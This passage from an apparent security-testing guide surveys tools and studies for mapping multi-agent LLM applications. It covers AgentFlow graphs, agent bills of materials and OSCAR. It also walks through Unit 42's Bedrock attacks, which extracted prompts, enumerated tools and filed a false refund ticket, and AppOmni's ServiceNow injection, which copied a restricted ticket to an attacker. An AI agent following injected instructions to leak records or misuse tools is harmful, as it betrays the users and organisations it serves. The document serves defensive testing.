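| *C* | Capabilities: tools, MCP servers and packaged skills | `web_search`, `send_email` |
| *S* | Memory | The session, named ResearchMem |
| *G* | Control policies | The approval rule for email |

Three graphs share these nodes.

The component graph uses undirected edges to connect components that belong together, such as an agent and its model, or a policy and the tool it protects.

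The control-flow graph records what can run next. Each possible step is a triple (*a*, *g*, *t*), which means that agent *a* can pass control to *t*, another agent or a tool, subject to policy *g*. If no policy applies, the graph has a direct edge *a* → *t*. Otherwise it has the path *a* → *g* → *t*, which shows a tester where the policy applies.

The data-flow graph shows where text can go. It has edges from prompts to agents, from agents to tools (call arguments) and from tools back to agents (results). It also has edges for messages between agents and for agents' memory reads and writes.

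Control and data need separate graphs because they can take different routes. In the coffee-grinder shop, for example, the note can travel from Research to Refunds through the customer's file.

### The connections in the example

For the research assistant, the connections are as follows.

| Graph | Connections |
|---|---|
| Component | ResearchAgent with its instructions, GPT-4o, `web_search`, the session and OpsAgent |
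| | OpsAgent with its instructions, GPT-4o, `send_email` and the session |
| | The approval rule with `send_email` |
| Control flow | ResearchAgent → `web_search` |
| | ResearchAgent → OpsAgent |
| | OpsAgent → approval rule → `send_email` |
| Data flow | Each agent's instructions → that agent |
| | ResearchAgent → `web_search` → ResearchAgent |
| | ResearchAgent → OpsAgent |
| | OpsAgent → `send_email` → OpsAgent |
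| | Each agent → the session → each agent |

The paper describes the session as shared by both agents, but the example's list of facts links it only to ResearchAgent. The table includes the session for OpsAgent too, because the map would otherwise omit a second way for text to get from one agent to the other.

AgentFlow produces these connections in three stages. It first recognises framework constructs and traces each name to its definition. For instance, `send_email` in OpsAgent's list of tools leads to an MCP tool with an approval setting. AgentFlow records the results as short facts, such as a transfer from ResearchAgent to OpsAgent. It then draws the connections inside each agent, and finally those between agents.

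One construct can produce several facts. For example, LangGraph's `Command`, which performs handoffs, produces a control-flow line from its `goto` argument and a data-flow line from its `update` argument.

### From a prompt to a dangerous tool

Once the graph exists, a tester can search it for risky routes. Wang and colleagues search for cases in which text from a prompt can influence a call to a sensitive tool. Write *p* ⇝ *a* if a route leads from *p* to *a*, with a label for the graph that contains the route. Let *P* be the chosen prompt sources, *K* the sensitive tools, and *E*ₐᵣ𝓰 the data-flow lines that carry an agent's arguments to a tool. The query is then

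{ (*p*, *a*, *c*) : *p* ∈ *P*, *a* ∈ *A*, *c* ∈ *K*, *p* ⇝ *a* in the data-flow graph, *a* ⇝ *c* in the control-flow graph, and (*a*, *c*) ∈ *E*ₐᵣ𝓰 }

It lists every combination of a prompt, an agent and a sensitive tool in which text from the prompt can reach the agent, the agent can cause the tool to run, and the agent writes the arguments for the call.

In the example, ResearchAgent's instructions can influence ResearchAgent, whose messages can reach OpsAgent. OpsAgent can run `send_email` and writes its arguments. If the analyst counts those instructions as a source, the query returns

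(ResearchAgent's instructions, OpsAgent, `send_email`).

It doesn't return a triple with ResearchAgent in the middle, because ResearchAgent never writes the email's arguments, even though control can pass from ResearchAgent to `send_email` through OpsAgent. Each finding therefore identifies the agent whose tool access the developer would need to restrict.

The approval rule does not remove the finding, because the query matches any route to the tool, including one through a policy node. A tester should check whether each finding's route includes such a node and look first at the routes that don't.

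The query also starts from prompts, so it doesn't directly trace text that arrives in a tool result, such as the stranger's comment that entered through `fetch_page` in the grinder case. The data-flow graph includes the line from that tool to Research, so a tester could write a second query that starts from every tool that reads outside material.

### What the program permits

The source code doesn't determine whether ResearchAgent will search the web, hand off or do neither, because that depends on the model's output during the run. AgentFlow includes all of these possibilities in its graph. Specialists call this over-approximation, which means including some routes that no run takes to avoid missing one that a run might take.

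Traces err in the other direction. Under ideal conditions, the lines found by the two methods would nest like this:

lines seen in traces ⊆ lines that can occur ⊆ lines found in the code

Comparing the graph from the code with the traces gives the tester a list of work. A line in the graph that appears in no trace is a branch to try next, and a line that appears only in a trace is one the analyser missed. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar combination, in which static analysis finds possible routes and directed fuzzing tries to exercise them by generating many inputs aimed at a chosen part of the program.

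A path in the graph shows only that an input could reach an agent or tool. A tester still has to run the application to learn what the model would do with that input.

### Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar

Two open-source tools did a simpler version of this job before AgentFlow. Agent-Wiz, from the company Repello AI, has separate parsers for ten frameworks, according to *Agent Wiz*, its page on PyPI, the main Python package index. The tool extracts agents, tools and the transitions between agents, saves them as a file of nodes and edges, and draws them as an interactive graph. With an OpenAI key, it can also generate a threat report from that graph.

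SplxAI, the security company that makes Agentic Radar, argues in *Introducing Agentic Radar* (2025) that black-box testing is not enough for agents, and that testers who know an application's architecture can aim their attacks better. The tool's `scan` command produces a web page with a graph of the application, lists of its tools and MCP servers, and a table that links tools to known kinds of vulnerability. PyPI's *Agentic Radar* lists five supported frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, OpenAI Agents, AutoGen and n8n, a platform for building workflows mostly by connecting boxes. The scan runs on the user's computer, so the source code stays private.

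A `test` command, which works only with OpenAI Agents, runs the application and sends hostile inputs to its agents. The results name each agent and show its input and output, so a tester sees more than the final answer. But a second model uses a written description of success, such as the output mentioning a certain word, to decide whether each attack succeeded. A team testing Research this way would need to check separately whether Research had sent an email.

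Both tools work mainly from the syntax tree, a structured version of the program's text. The tree is enough to find an agent's list of tools, but following a name in that list to its definition elsewhere takes further analysis. Wang and colleagues compared all three tools on 60 projects, 20 from each of the three frameworks they all support.

| | Agent-Wiz | Agentic Radar | AgentFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
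| Projects analysed | 60 | 31 | 59 |
| Agents found | 284 | 149 | 738 |
| Tools and other capabilities found | 35 | 54 | 314 |
| Control-flow lines | 185 | 352 | 639 |
| Data-flow lines | 0 | 0 | 1,222 |
| Median nodes per project | 4 | 2.5 | 17 |
| Median edges per project | 0 | 2 | 28 |

AgentFlow ran out of time on one large project, while Agentic Radar failed on 29. Those failures probably lowered Agentic Radar's medians. The median count for the 31 projects it could read would be a whole number, so its median of 2.5 suggests that the researchers counted some failed projects as empty graphs. On those 31 projects, Agentic Radar found about nine nodes on average, compared with about 33 for AgentFlow, though AgentFlow's average covers more projects. Agent-Wiz's median of zero means it found no connections in at least half of the projects.

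These counts don't measure accuracy. AgentFlow may have found agents that the others missed, or it may have a broader definition of an agent. Two of the researchers checked its graphs against the source code, but the paper gives no error rate for the nodes and lines in this comparison.

AgentFlow's raw graphs are also much larger than the table suggests. Across all 5,399 projects, the median was 208 nodes and 206 edges. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but much of it is probably because the researchers merged each tool's output into common categories before comparing them. Testers will probably need to filter the raw graph to make it readable.

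Agent-Wiz still has a practical advantage in its range. It supports Google's ADK and AutoGen's group chats, which AgentFlow doesn't.

### Is Agentic Radar still maintained?

Agentic Radar is free to download, but its last release, version 0.14.1, dates from 27 November 2025, according to the package metadata in DepScope's *agentic-radar*. The security company Zscaler had bought SplxAI a few weeks earlier. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Zscaler planned to add SplxAI's asset discovery and automated red teaming to its platform.

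Sites that track open-source projects disagree about whether Agentic Radar is still being developed. In October 2026, beam's *splx-ai/agentic-radar* labelled the project stale, with the last code change ten months earlier. Enterprise DNA's *Agentic Radar*, an automatically compiled listing from late 2026, puts the last change seven days before its check. Somebody may have resumed work in November, but the listing's figures deserve little trust. It counts one release in the previous 90 days, yet dates the newest release to a year earlier. It also gives a median wait of 229 days for a first reply to a reported problem.

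DepScope doesn't list the Agentic Radar package as deprecated, so it seems fair to call it usable, but it has had no new release for a year, and agent frameworks have changed considerably in that time. Testers should try it on a small application whose agents and handoffs they already know before relying on its scans.

### An agent bill of materials

A software bill of materials lists the packages in a program so that the owner can tell, for example, whether a newly discovered flaw affects the program. AI versions add models and datasets. An agent bill of materials must also record which components belong to which agent.

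If the shop's developer moved `issue_refund` from Refunds to Research, the application would become much more dangerous, because the agent that reads strangers' web pages could then pay out money. A list of parts would be the same before and after, with four agents and five tools, so only a record of the connections would show the change.

AgentFlow gets this record from the component graph as a set of pairs (*a*, *x*), where *x* is a prompt, model, tool, memory or other agent connected to agent *a*. The paper's formula allows a connection through any number of lines. Read literally, the formula would also list OpsAgent's email tool under ResearchAgent, and could connect two agents that only share a model. The paper's description refers to the components bound to each agent, and a useful bill of materials should include only those direct connections.

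Wang and colleagues compared AgentFlow with three existing tools on 100 projects.

| | Components | Relationships between agents and components |
|---|---|---|
| Trusera AI-BOM | 3,615 | 0 |
| Drako Agent BOM | 971 | 0 |
| Cisco AI BOM | 141 | 22 |
| AgentFlow | 2,295 | 1,008 |

Trusera's tool produced the longest list, but it contained mostly models and software packages, and no agents. Nearly all the relationships Cisco's tool found were between an agent and its model. AgentFlow found 403 relationships between an agent and a tool or other capability, and 50 between two agents.

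Fifty is small for a sample in which AgentFlow found 784 agents. Many of the projects may not delegate much. Others may delegate through the developer's own code instead of a framework construct, and AgentFlow has trouble recognising that. Agents may therefore work together even if the agent bill of materials shows no connections between them.

### Risks in 5,399 public projects

Wang and colleagues then ran the prompt-to-tool query on AgentZoo, a collection of Python projects from GitHub. They searched for programs that import one of the five supported frameworks and removed copies, archived projects and any without recognisable agent code. AgentFlow reported a risk in 238 of the remaining 5,399 projects, or 4.4%.

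| Framework | Constructs AgentFlow recognises | Projects | Projects with a reported risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 48 | 442 | 63 (14.3%) |
| LangChain and LangGraph | 27 | 3,823 | 133 (3.5%) |
| CrewAI | 15 | 947 | 10 (1.1%) |
| LlamaIndex | 22 | 146 | 27 (18.5%) |
| Semantic Kernel | 31 | 41 | 5 (12.2%) |
| Total | 143 | 5,399 | 238 (4.4%) |

These percentages can't be used to rank the frameworks by safety. CrewAI has the lowest rate, but AgentFlow recognises the fewest constructs in CrewAI code, so it may be missing more. The overall figure depends heavily on LangChain and LangGraph, which make up 71% of the collection. Public code includes tutorials and abandoned experiments, so 4.4% is not an estimate for applications with real customers.

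Of the 238 affected projects, 129 had a route to a tool that sends something outside the application, 74 to one that accesses files, 42 to one that queries a database, and 41 to one that runs commands or code. Some projects had routes to more than one kind. In the shop, `email_supplier` would fall into the most common group.

Two of the researchers read the source code behind 100 of the reports and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. With a sample of that size, the true precision could plausibly be between about 64% and 81%. The 238 projects produced 4,357 reports, an average of 18 each, so several in the sample may have come from the same project, which would widen the range.

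Of the 27 false alarms, 25 had a real route from the prompt to the tool. The researchers rejected them because the tool could do less harm than AgentFlow assumed. Thirteen involved tools that only read local files, seven involved read-only database queries, and five involved calculators that couldn't run general code.

A tester may want to keep some of the rejected ones. In the shop, `look_up_order` only reads data, but it supplied the address that Research emailed to a stranger. Whether a read-only tool is harmless depends on where its output can go next, so judging it requires the whole graph.

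The researchers also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but no AgentFlow report, and found nine risks it had missed. The main causes were developers' own wrappers around commands or groups of tools, custom code for coordinating agents, tools attached while the program runs, and some of LangGraph's ways of connecting state and tools. This sample isn't enough to estimate the share of all risks that AgentFlow misses, because that would require knowing how many unreported agents with powerful tools the collection contains.

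The audit involved reading code, not attacking the applications. A confirmed report therefore shows that the program lets text from a prompt influence a dangerous call, but not how often a current model would follow a hostile instruction there. The median project took 14 seconds to analyze on a large server, and 95% finished within 164 seconds, so a team could run the analysis after every code change.

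### What source code leaves out

AgentFlow analyses Python programs written with one of five agent frameworks. Wang and colleagues exclude finished products such as Claude Code, and low-code platforms such as Dify, where people build agents mostly through forms and menus. The shop could therefore use AgentFlow if its developer had chosen LangGraph in Python, but not if the same design used Microsoft's .NET libraries.

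AgentFlow uses written rules for each framework, so those rules must change whenever the framework does. Defaults are particularly difficult to handle because some frameworks add handoffs automatically, and an analyser that looked only for declarations would miss them.

The graph may also lack tools that an MCP server supplies at run time, so a tester should add the live server's tool list to it.

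AgentFlow also treats each tool mostly as a single point and doesn't analyse everything inside it. In the shop, this could hide the route from Research to Refunds. `save_note` is an ordinary function that writes to the shop's own database, and other ordinary code later loads the note into Refunds' context, so neither needs a framework construct for memory. The developers would have to tell the tester about this store, or a conventional program analyser would have to find it and add it to the graph.

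### How far a flaw beneath a tool travels

Tools also depend on third-party code. Research's `fetch_page` might use a web request library with a publicly known vulnerability. A software bill of materials would list the library, and an agent bill of materials would show that Research can call the tool. Even with both, the shop wouldn't know whether the vulnerability has any effect when Research calls `fetch_page`, or whether that effect ever reaches the model.

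In October 2026, *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* introduced OSCAR, a method for finding how vulnerabilities in open-source software (OSS) affect agent systems. OSCAR runs the same task twice with the same input and settings, once with the vulnerable version of a library and once with the repaired version, and compares detailed records of the two runs. Since the versions may differ in other ways, it also uses the public description of the flaw and its repair to determine which differences between the records the flaw caused.

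Suppose a tool should read files from only one folder. The vulnerable version opens a file outside that folder, and the repaired version rejects the request. OSCAR starts from the forbidden read and follows the file's contents through the tool result and the program that runs the agent, to see whether they reach the text the model receives.

The researchers began with 52 vulnerabilities in MCP servers, agent tools and the libraries they depend on, and saw a real effect in 51. They later applied OSCAR to five programs for running agents, such as Goose and OpenCode, within ARIS, an open-source research system.

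| Furthest point the effect reached | Initial study | ARIS |
|---|---|---|
| The computer or an outside service | 4 | 4 |
| The tool result, but not the model | 15 | 0 |
| The text the model received | 32 | 5 |
| Total | 51 | 9 |

In the initial study, 19 effects stopped before reaching the model. In nine cases, the program running the agent removed or replaced the relevant text. In six, it converted an image or other embedded data into a form that no longer carried the effect, and in the remaining four, the tool result contained no mention of it. Stopping an effect from reaching the model does not undo the harm. For example, if a flaw has written a file in the wrong place, the file is still there after the program shortens the tool's reply.

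The ARIS test also shows how much a list of vulnerable packages can overstate the danger in a particular task. A scanner matched the five programs' 5,941 dependency entries to 303 known vulnerabilities. The researchers kept 25 cases in which normal use of the agent could reach the vulnerable function. OSCAR confirmed an effect in only nine of these. In the other 16, it found either no effect or too little evidence to attribute one to the flaw.

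The nine cases come from only five flaws. One flaw in the web-request library Requests exposed a stored password or similar credential in three of the programs, and the credential reached the model each time. Another flaw caused a phone-control tool to save a screenshot outside the permitted folder in three programs, and the model received no sign of it each time. In this small sample, the kind of flaw seems to have mattered more than which program ran the agent.

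A separate test compared OSCAR with a simpler check of whether the vulnerable code was reachable, using 28 cases with a real effect and 22 without. OSCAR found 27 of the 28 effects and the reachability check found all 28, but the reachability check also raised 16 false alarms, compared with one for OSCAR. OSCAR correctly identified the furthest point in 24 of the 28 real cases. Its mistakes came mainly when a program had rewritten a tool result, which caused OSCAR to mistake an error message for the effect or lose track of the effect.

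The researchers chose inputs and environments that would trigger each flaw, so their results don't show how often the flaws occur in everyday use. For example, the test machine needed a stored password and a suitable web server for the credential to leak. OSCAR also analyzes only as far as the text one model receives. If Research received the shop's password in a tool result, a tester would still have to follow the lines for reports, messages and memory to see which other agents could get it.

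Even a full trace of the model's calls and the tool's replies would look normal for the misplaced screenshot. The researchers confirmed the misplacement by inspecting the file system. A tester who suspects a flaw beneath a tool likewise needs to compare files and network records from before and after the run.

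## Amazon Bedrock: finding sub-agents through a chat window

A tester without source code or traces can still learn a lot from an application's answers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes such a test in *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, which came out by early April 2026. The test targeted Amazon Bedrock Agents, an AWS service for building and running agents. As an ordinary user of a chat window, the team found out what the sub-agents did, sent instructions to the ones it chose, and got one to file an unauthorised ticket. The team had left Bedrock's optional protections off, and turning one on stopped every attack.

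The team ran the test in its own AWS accounts, on a sample application that AWS publishes for training workshops. The application helps people manage their energy use. It has one orchestrator, which AWS calls a supervisor, and three sub-agents, which AWS calls collaborators. Forecasting predicts energy consumption, Solar advises on solar panels, and Peak Load deals with the times of highest demand. (These short names are for convenience.)

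### Why the mode decides which agent reads a message

AWS's *Introducing multi-agent collaboration capability for Amazon Bedrock (preview)* describes two modes that a developer chooses between when setting up a supervisor. In supervisor mode, the supervisor reads every request. It may rephrase the request or split it into parts, and it combines the collaborators' results into one answer.

```
customer → supervisor → collaborators → supervisor → customer
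```

In supervisor with routing mode, each request first goes to a router, a model call that only sorts requests. If one collaborator clearly fits, the router sends the request straight to it, which saves time. Otherwise the supervisor handles it.

```
customer → router
             ├─ one clear match → that collaborator → customer
             └─ anything else   → supervisor → collaborators → supervisor → customer
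```

Suppose a customer asks how often to clean solar panels. In supervisor mode, the supervisor writes a task for the Solar sub-agent and reads Solar's reply before the customer does. In routing mode, Solar gets the customer's original request and replies directly to the customer, so the supervisor sees neither message. If only the supervisor's instructions included a rule against promising refunds, that rule would apply to this exchange in supervisor mode but not in routing mode. A tester who sees a refusal also needs to know the mode to work out which agent refused.

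The developer can also let the supervisor share the conversation history with its collaborators, in which case Solar may receive the customer's exact words even in supervisor mode. Collaborators can have collaborators of their own. At launch, AWS set an adjustable limit of three layers, so a tester who finds three specialists may have found only the top layer of a larger team.

The router can also send a message to the wrong agent. In *Avoiding Incorrect Routing in Bedrock Multi-Agent Collaboration*, a question on AWS's help forum, a developer describes an application where one collaborator adds items and another displays them. Just after a user added an item, a request to view items sometimes went to the agent that adds them, possibly because the router's default prompt includes the earlier conversation. A tester should therefore send each message several times, each time in a new session.

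### What the default templates reveal

Unit 42 first identified the mode. Bedrock builds each agent's context from a prompt template, a standard text with gaps for the developer's instructions, the tools and the user's question. AWS publishes its default templates in *Advanced prompt templates*, so an attacker can study them without access to any particular application.

The router's template contains a labelled list of agents and an instruction to name the best match, while the supervisor's template contains a tool for sending messages to collaborators and to the user. Unit 42 wrote a message that referred to both features, so that the model's reply would depend on which one was in its context. The reply appeared in the chat window and showed which mode was in use.

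This worked because the application used the default templates. Bedrock uses these unless developers replace them, according to AWS's *PromptConfiguration*. A custom template might have stopped this particular message from working, though Unit 42 didn't test one. A router and a supervisor would still handle the same request differently, and an attacker could look for other signs of that difference, so a custom template would at best delay the attacker.

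### Learning the collaborators' roles

The next step was to find out which collaborators existed, and only the supervisor could give a useful answer. Under the default template, collaborators have no information about each other and can communicate with each other only through the supervisor, so Solar couldn't describe Forecasting. The router has a list of the agents, but its template allows it to return only a classification.

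In supervisor mode, any question reaches the supervisor. In routing mode, the question first has to get past the router. The router's default template lists three kinds of request that it should label "undecidable", which sends them to the supervisor:

- requests that need several collaborators;
- requests that are ambiguous or too complex;
- requests that are not relevant to any collaborator.

A question about the whole team is outside the scope of the Forecasting, Solar and Peak Load sub-agents, so it tends to reach the supervisor. Unit 42 could therefore use the same message in both modes without knowing which one was active, though it did need to know the mode for the next step.

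The supervisor's template also forbids it to disclose its tools and agents, and gives it a standard refusal for anyone who asks. Unit 42 got the supervisor to describe in general terms what help was available by giving it a plausible reason to do so, without asking directly about its tools or agents. The prohibition is only text in the supervisor's context, so it works only when the model recognises that the rule covers a request.

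The answers revealed each collaborator's purpose but not its exact name or identifier. That is enough for a tester to fill in the "role" row of a map and choose where to look next. The answers are less reliable than a configuration file, because a model can leave out an agent or describe one that doesn't exist. Unit 42 could check them because it owned the application. For an outside tester, each role is a guess until an ordinary request in that collaborator's field gives a result that supports it.

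### Reaching a chosen collaborator

A tester who knows that Solar exists still has to get a test message to it. AWS's launch article recommends testing each collaborator separately before connecting it to a supervisor. This is a reasonable start, but AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP02 Conduct context-aware penetration testing with multi-agent attack simulation* warns that testing agents only in isolation misses failures in the delegation between them. Unit 42 tested the delegation by sending every message through the chat window.

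In supervisor mode, the supervisor may reword or shorten the message before Solar receives it, so the message had to make clear which specialist it was for and reach that specialist unchanged. In routing mode, the message had to look like an ordinary request in the specialist's field so that the router would choose that specialist. Unit 42 wrote a separate template for each mode, using what it had learned about the collaborators' roles.

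If such a test fails, the tester should first check whether the message reached the collaborator unchanged.

### Observing what the collaborator does

Unit 42 demonstrated three attacks on individual collaborators, each in one mode.

| Aim | Mode | Collaborator | Result | Where the result appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn its instructions | Supervisor | Solar | A paraphrase of its role, abilities and rules | Chat |
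| Learn its tools | Routing | Peak Load | Each tool's purpose, required inputs and expected outputs | Chat |
| Misuse a tool | Supervisor | Solar | A ticket for a refund and free credits | Tool log |

The team recovered only a paraphrase of Solar's system prompt, but it was detailed enough to reveal Solar's rules. The information about Peak Load's tools may be more useful to an attacker, because the required inputs show what a valid call must contain. Agent Interrogator, covered in the next section, automates this kind of questioning about tools.

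Solar has a tool for creating support tickets, which it should use only for solar panel problems that it can't resolve automatically. Unit 42 got Solar to create a ticket with a false complaint and a request for compensation. The tool log shows that Solar called the tool with the exact content Unit 42 had supplied.

That log, not the chat, is the evidence that the attack worked, but it shows only that the tool ran. Whether a real business would then pay a refund depends on how it handles tickets. The attacker has only sent a misleading request if an employee reads each ticket. But if another program pays refunds automatically, the attack leads to a payment, and the map needs a line from the ticket system to that program.

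An application's owner can get this evidence from Bedrock's own traces. According to AWS's *Track agent's step-by-step reasoning process using trace*, they include:

- the name of the collaborator that produced each step;
- the caller chain, which lists the agents that passed the request along;
- the router's input and output;
- the name of each function an agent called, with its arguments;
- whether a guardrail, Bedrock's filter for harmful or forbidden content, intervened.

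For the ticket, the caller chain would show the delegation path from the supervisor to Solar, and the function's arguments would contain the false complaint. If the application was in routing mode, the router's record would also show that. A team testing its own application can therefore skip the guesswork of the first two steps and use the chat only to check whether an outsider could get the same information.

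### One application, one model and no success rates

Unit 42's study reports one successful example of each attack but not the number of attempts, so it shows that these attacks can work but not how often. Three aims, three collaborators and two modes make 18 possible combinations, and the study shows three of them. It doesn't show, for example, whether Solar would have created the ticket in routing mode, or whether Forecasting would have revealed its tools. The MASLEAK and ReMAS experiments do measure how much of an application's hidden structure an outsider can recover.

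Every agent in Unit 42's test ran on one model, Amazon's Nova Premier. The result may not hold for an application that uses another model, since models responded very differently to the attacks in MultiAgentDojo.

The pre-processing step, in which a model checks and classifies each request before the supervisor or router gets it, was also off, as was the guardrail against prompt attacks. These conditions favoured the attacker but weren't unusual. Bedrock leaves pre-processing off by default, and AWS's launch walkthrough mentions guardrails as an option and then continues with the default settings. A developer who followed it would have built an application much like the one Unit 42 attacked.

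Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. The attacks were ordinary prompt injections against a service that worked as designed, and the fix was to change the application's settings.

### What the guardrail stopped

AWS suggested turning on the built-in guardrail against prompt attacks, and Unit 42 confirmed that it stopped every attack in the study. Unit 42 also reports that properly configured pre-processing blocks them. This is probably the study's most useful result for a developer with an existing Bedrock application, because neither protection requires changes to the agents.

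But a guardrail can be on with different settings. According to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, an owner chooses how strict the filter is and whether it blocks attacks or only records them. Of the two tiers, Classic and Standard, only Standard checks for attempts to extract system prompts and other confidential settings, which is close to what Unit 42 did in two of its three attacks on collaborators. Unit 42's study doesn't report the tier or the strictness, so a team that wants the same protection should test its own settings.

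Those tests should include harmless requests too. Customers sometimes have good reasons to ask what an assistant can do, and a filter that blocks such questions would annoy them. Unit 42 doesn't report how many ordinary requests the guardrail blocked.

All of the attacks also came from the user. AWS defines prompt attacks as user prompts, and Unit 42 typed its messages into the chat. The study therefore provides no evidence about instructions hidden in a web page or document that a collaborator opens later. In the coffee-grinder shop, a filter on the customer's messages would have missed the attack because the hostile text was on a forum.

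AWS says guardrails reduce the likelihood of a successful injection and recommends also checking inputs in the application's own code. For Solar's ticket tool, the code could reject any ticket that lacks a panel's serial number and a fault from a fixed list. It could also take the customer's identity from the login instead of from the agent. These checks would work even if the model had followed the attacker's instructions, because they don't depend on recognising the message as an attack.

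### Bedrock Agents in maintenance mode

Amazon has since renamed the service Bedrock Agents Classic and closed it to new customers on July 30, 2026. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, existing agents keep running with no planned end date, but the service won't get new features or models. Testers will therefore still encounter these applications for some time, often running on older models.

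The replacement is AgentCore. A developer can connect a supervisor to other agents by offering those agents as MCP tools, but AWS calls the routing mode "not straightforward today". A developer who wants a router has to write one or use another framework, so new AgentCore applications may not share the templates that made the mode recognisable. A tester still has to find out whether a message goes through a central agent or straight to a specialist.

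Replacing Bedrock's agent loop with custom code can also accidentally weaken an application's protection. When a program calls a Bedrock model directly through AWS's `InvokeModel` function, the developer must mark which text came from the user. Without those marks, the filter doesn't check for prompt attacks. A team that makes this change should repeat its guardrail tests afterward.

### ServiceNow: agents connected by default

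In Bedrock, the developer adds each collaborator to the supervisor by hand, but ServiceNow's Now Assist can make connections between agents without anyone deliberately adding them. ServiceNow sells software for companies' internal work, such as IT support tickets, and Now Assist adds AI agents to it. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni published an attack by its researcher Aaron Costello that used these automatic connections.

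AppOmni identifies three conditions for one agent to get help from another, all of which the default settings met:

- the underlying model supports agent discovery, which is ServiceNow's name for finding other agents that can help;
- the agents are on the same team, and the platform automatically groups agents that a company publishes to the same channel, such as its main chat assistant;
- the agents are discoverable, as every agent is when a company publishes it.

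Costello set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. No workflow connected the two. Costello then used an account that could create tickets but couldn't read other people's, and hid an instruction in the description of a new ticket.

1. The administrator asked the first agent to process the new ticket, and the agent read the hidden instruction.
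2. The instruction called for work that this agent couldn't do, so the platform searched the team for an agent that could, and found the one that manages records.
3. That agent read a restricted ticket and copied its contents into the attacker's ticket.
4. The attacker opened their own ticket and read the copied text.

The record agent could open the restricted ticket because Now Assist ran it with the administrator's permissions. ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* (2025) describes this as a feature because it shows on whose behalf an agent acted. Running the agent this way also makes it a confused deputy when it follows text written by someone other than the administrator. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user an administrator's role and to email record contents to an outside address.

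ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. Costello hid the attack in a stored ticket, while Unit 42 typed its attacks into a chat, and AppOmni doesn't report a success rate, so the results don't show whether ServiceNow's protection is worse than Bedrock's guardrail. MIT's AI Agent Index classifies AppOmni's report as risk research, not as an incident. AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents for this kind of attack.

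ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Costello largely agreed about the cause, telling The Hacker News (2025) that it "isn't a bug in the AI" but a result of the default configuration. Most of the remedies are therefore settings. AppOmni recommends requiring human approval for tools that change records or send email, and splitting agents into small teams that each have one job. In Costello's example, separate teams would have kept the ticket agent from finding the record agent. Another setting can override the approval requirement by making an agent's tools run without approval, but ServiceNow leaves it off by default.

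A black-box tester would have trouble finding these connections, because the record agent acts only when another agent needs it. A tester with read access can look them up. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* (2025) lists database tables that record the teams, their members, each agent's tools and the tools that ran. The tester can draw the map from these tables in three steps.

1. Draw a line in both directions between every two discoverable agents on the same team.
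2. Draw a line from each agent to each of its tools.
3. Use the record of tools that ran to mark which lines agents have actually used. ServiceNow keeps these entries for 13 months.

If the coffee-grinder shop published all four of its agents to one channel, the first step would give the same 12 delegations as the default handoffs in Microsoft's Python framework, including the risky one from Research to Refunds.

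Cloud account permissions can connect agents in the same way. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, a security vendor's summary of later work by Unit 42, reports that the roles AgentCore automatically generates let any agent in an account start any other. AWS's security team considered this intended but unsuitable for live applications. A tester mapping an AgentCore application should therefore check each agent's role permissions as well as the delegations in the code.

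## Agent Interrogator: asking an agent what it can do

Unit 42 questioned its Bedrock application by hand. Agent Interrogator, an open-source Python library, automates that kind of questioning and turns the answers into a list of the agent's tools. Samson (2025) introduced and tested it in *Interrogators*, a master's student's paper from the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. The library found nearly every tool on a small test agent but missed some on a larger one, and it doesn't question sub-agents.

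### From a conversation to an inventory

To connect the library to an application, a tester writes one function that takes a question, sends it to the application and returns the reply. The function can call a web address or type into a chat page through an automated browser, so the tester needs no more access than a customer. A second model, GPT-4.1 in Samson's tests, interprets the replies.

The library first asks about broad capabilities, such as handling email, and adapts its later questions to the answers. It then asks which callable tools provide each capability. The setting `max_iterations` limits the number of rounds of questions.

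Suppose a tester could talk directly to Research, the agent in the coffee-grinder shop that reads web pages. The first stage might find that Research reads pages, keeps notes on customers and contacts suppliers. The second stage might then produce this entry:

```
Capability: contact suppliers
  Function: email_supplier
    recipient   text   required
    subject     text   optional
    body        text   required
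  Returns: success or failure
```

The recipient is a parameter, so the model chooses who gets the email, and a tester would want to look into that first. The entry doesn't show whether the program checks the address against a list of suppliers, or whether an employee has to approve the message. An inventory like this fills in the map's row for tools and most of its row for roles, but leaves permissions and approvals blank.

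The inventory is also second-hand. The target describes its tools in its own words, the second model converts that description into names and parameters, and either can make a mistake.

### Three versions of a vulnerable bank

Samson targeted the Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent, a deliberately insecure banking assistant built with LangChain for security practice. One of its two functions, `get_current_user`, lets the agent help establish who the customer is, which the surrounding program should do instead.

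Samson ran the interrogation 20 times each on this agent, a version with Gmail tools added from an MCP server, and a control version with no tools.

| Version | Function | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Each of the two banking functions | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| With Gmail | Each of the first nine functions discovered | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| With Gmail | `gmail_remove_label_from_email` | 15 of 20 (75%) |
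| With Gmail | `gmail_remove_label_from_conversation` | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| With Gmail | `gmail_reply_to_email` | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| No tools | None | No run invented one |

The interrogator found the Gmail tools even though the agent's written prompts didn't mention them, because the model still received their schemas from the MCP server. Leaving a tool out of the system prompt therefore doesn't hide it from this kind of questioning.

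*Interrogators* also reports 100% detection on both versions with tools, but that figure describes the best runs. An average run found 10.75 of the 12 functions in the Gmail rows, or about 90%. This average obscures how often particular functions were missed, because all the misses fell on the same three. No more than nine of the 20 runs can have found all 12 functions. The function missed most often sends text to other people, and a tester relying on a single run would have had a better than even chance of missing it.

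### How much repetition helps

If the runs are independent, the formula for repeated attacks in the AgentSeer section also gives the chance of finding a tool at least once. For the reply function, three runs give 1 − 0.55³, or about 83%. The same calculation for all three functions gives:

| One run | Three runs | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 55% | 91% | 98% |
| 45% | 83% | 95% |

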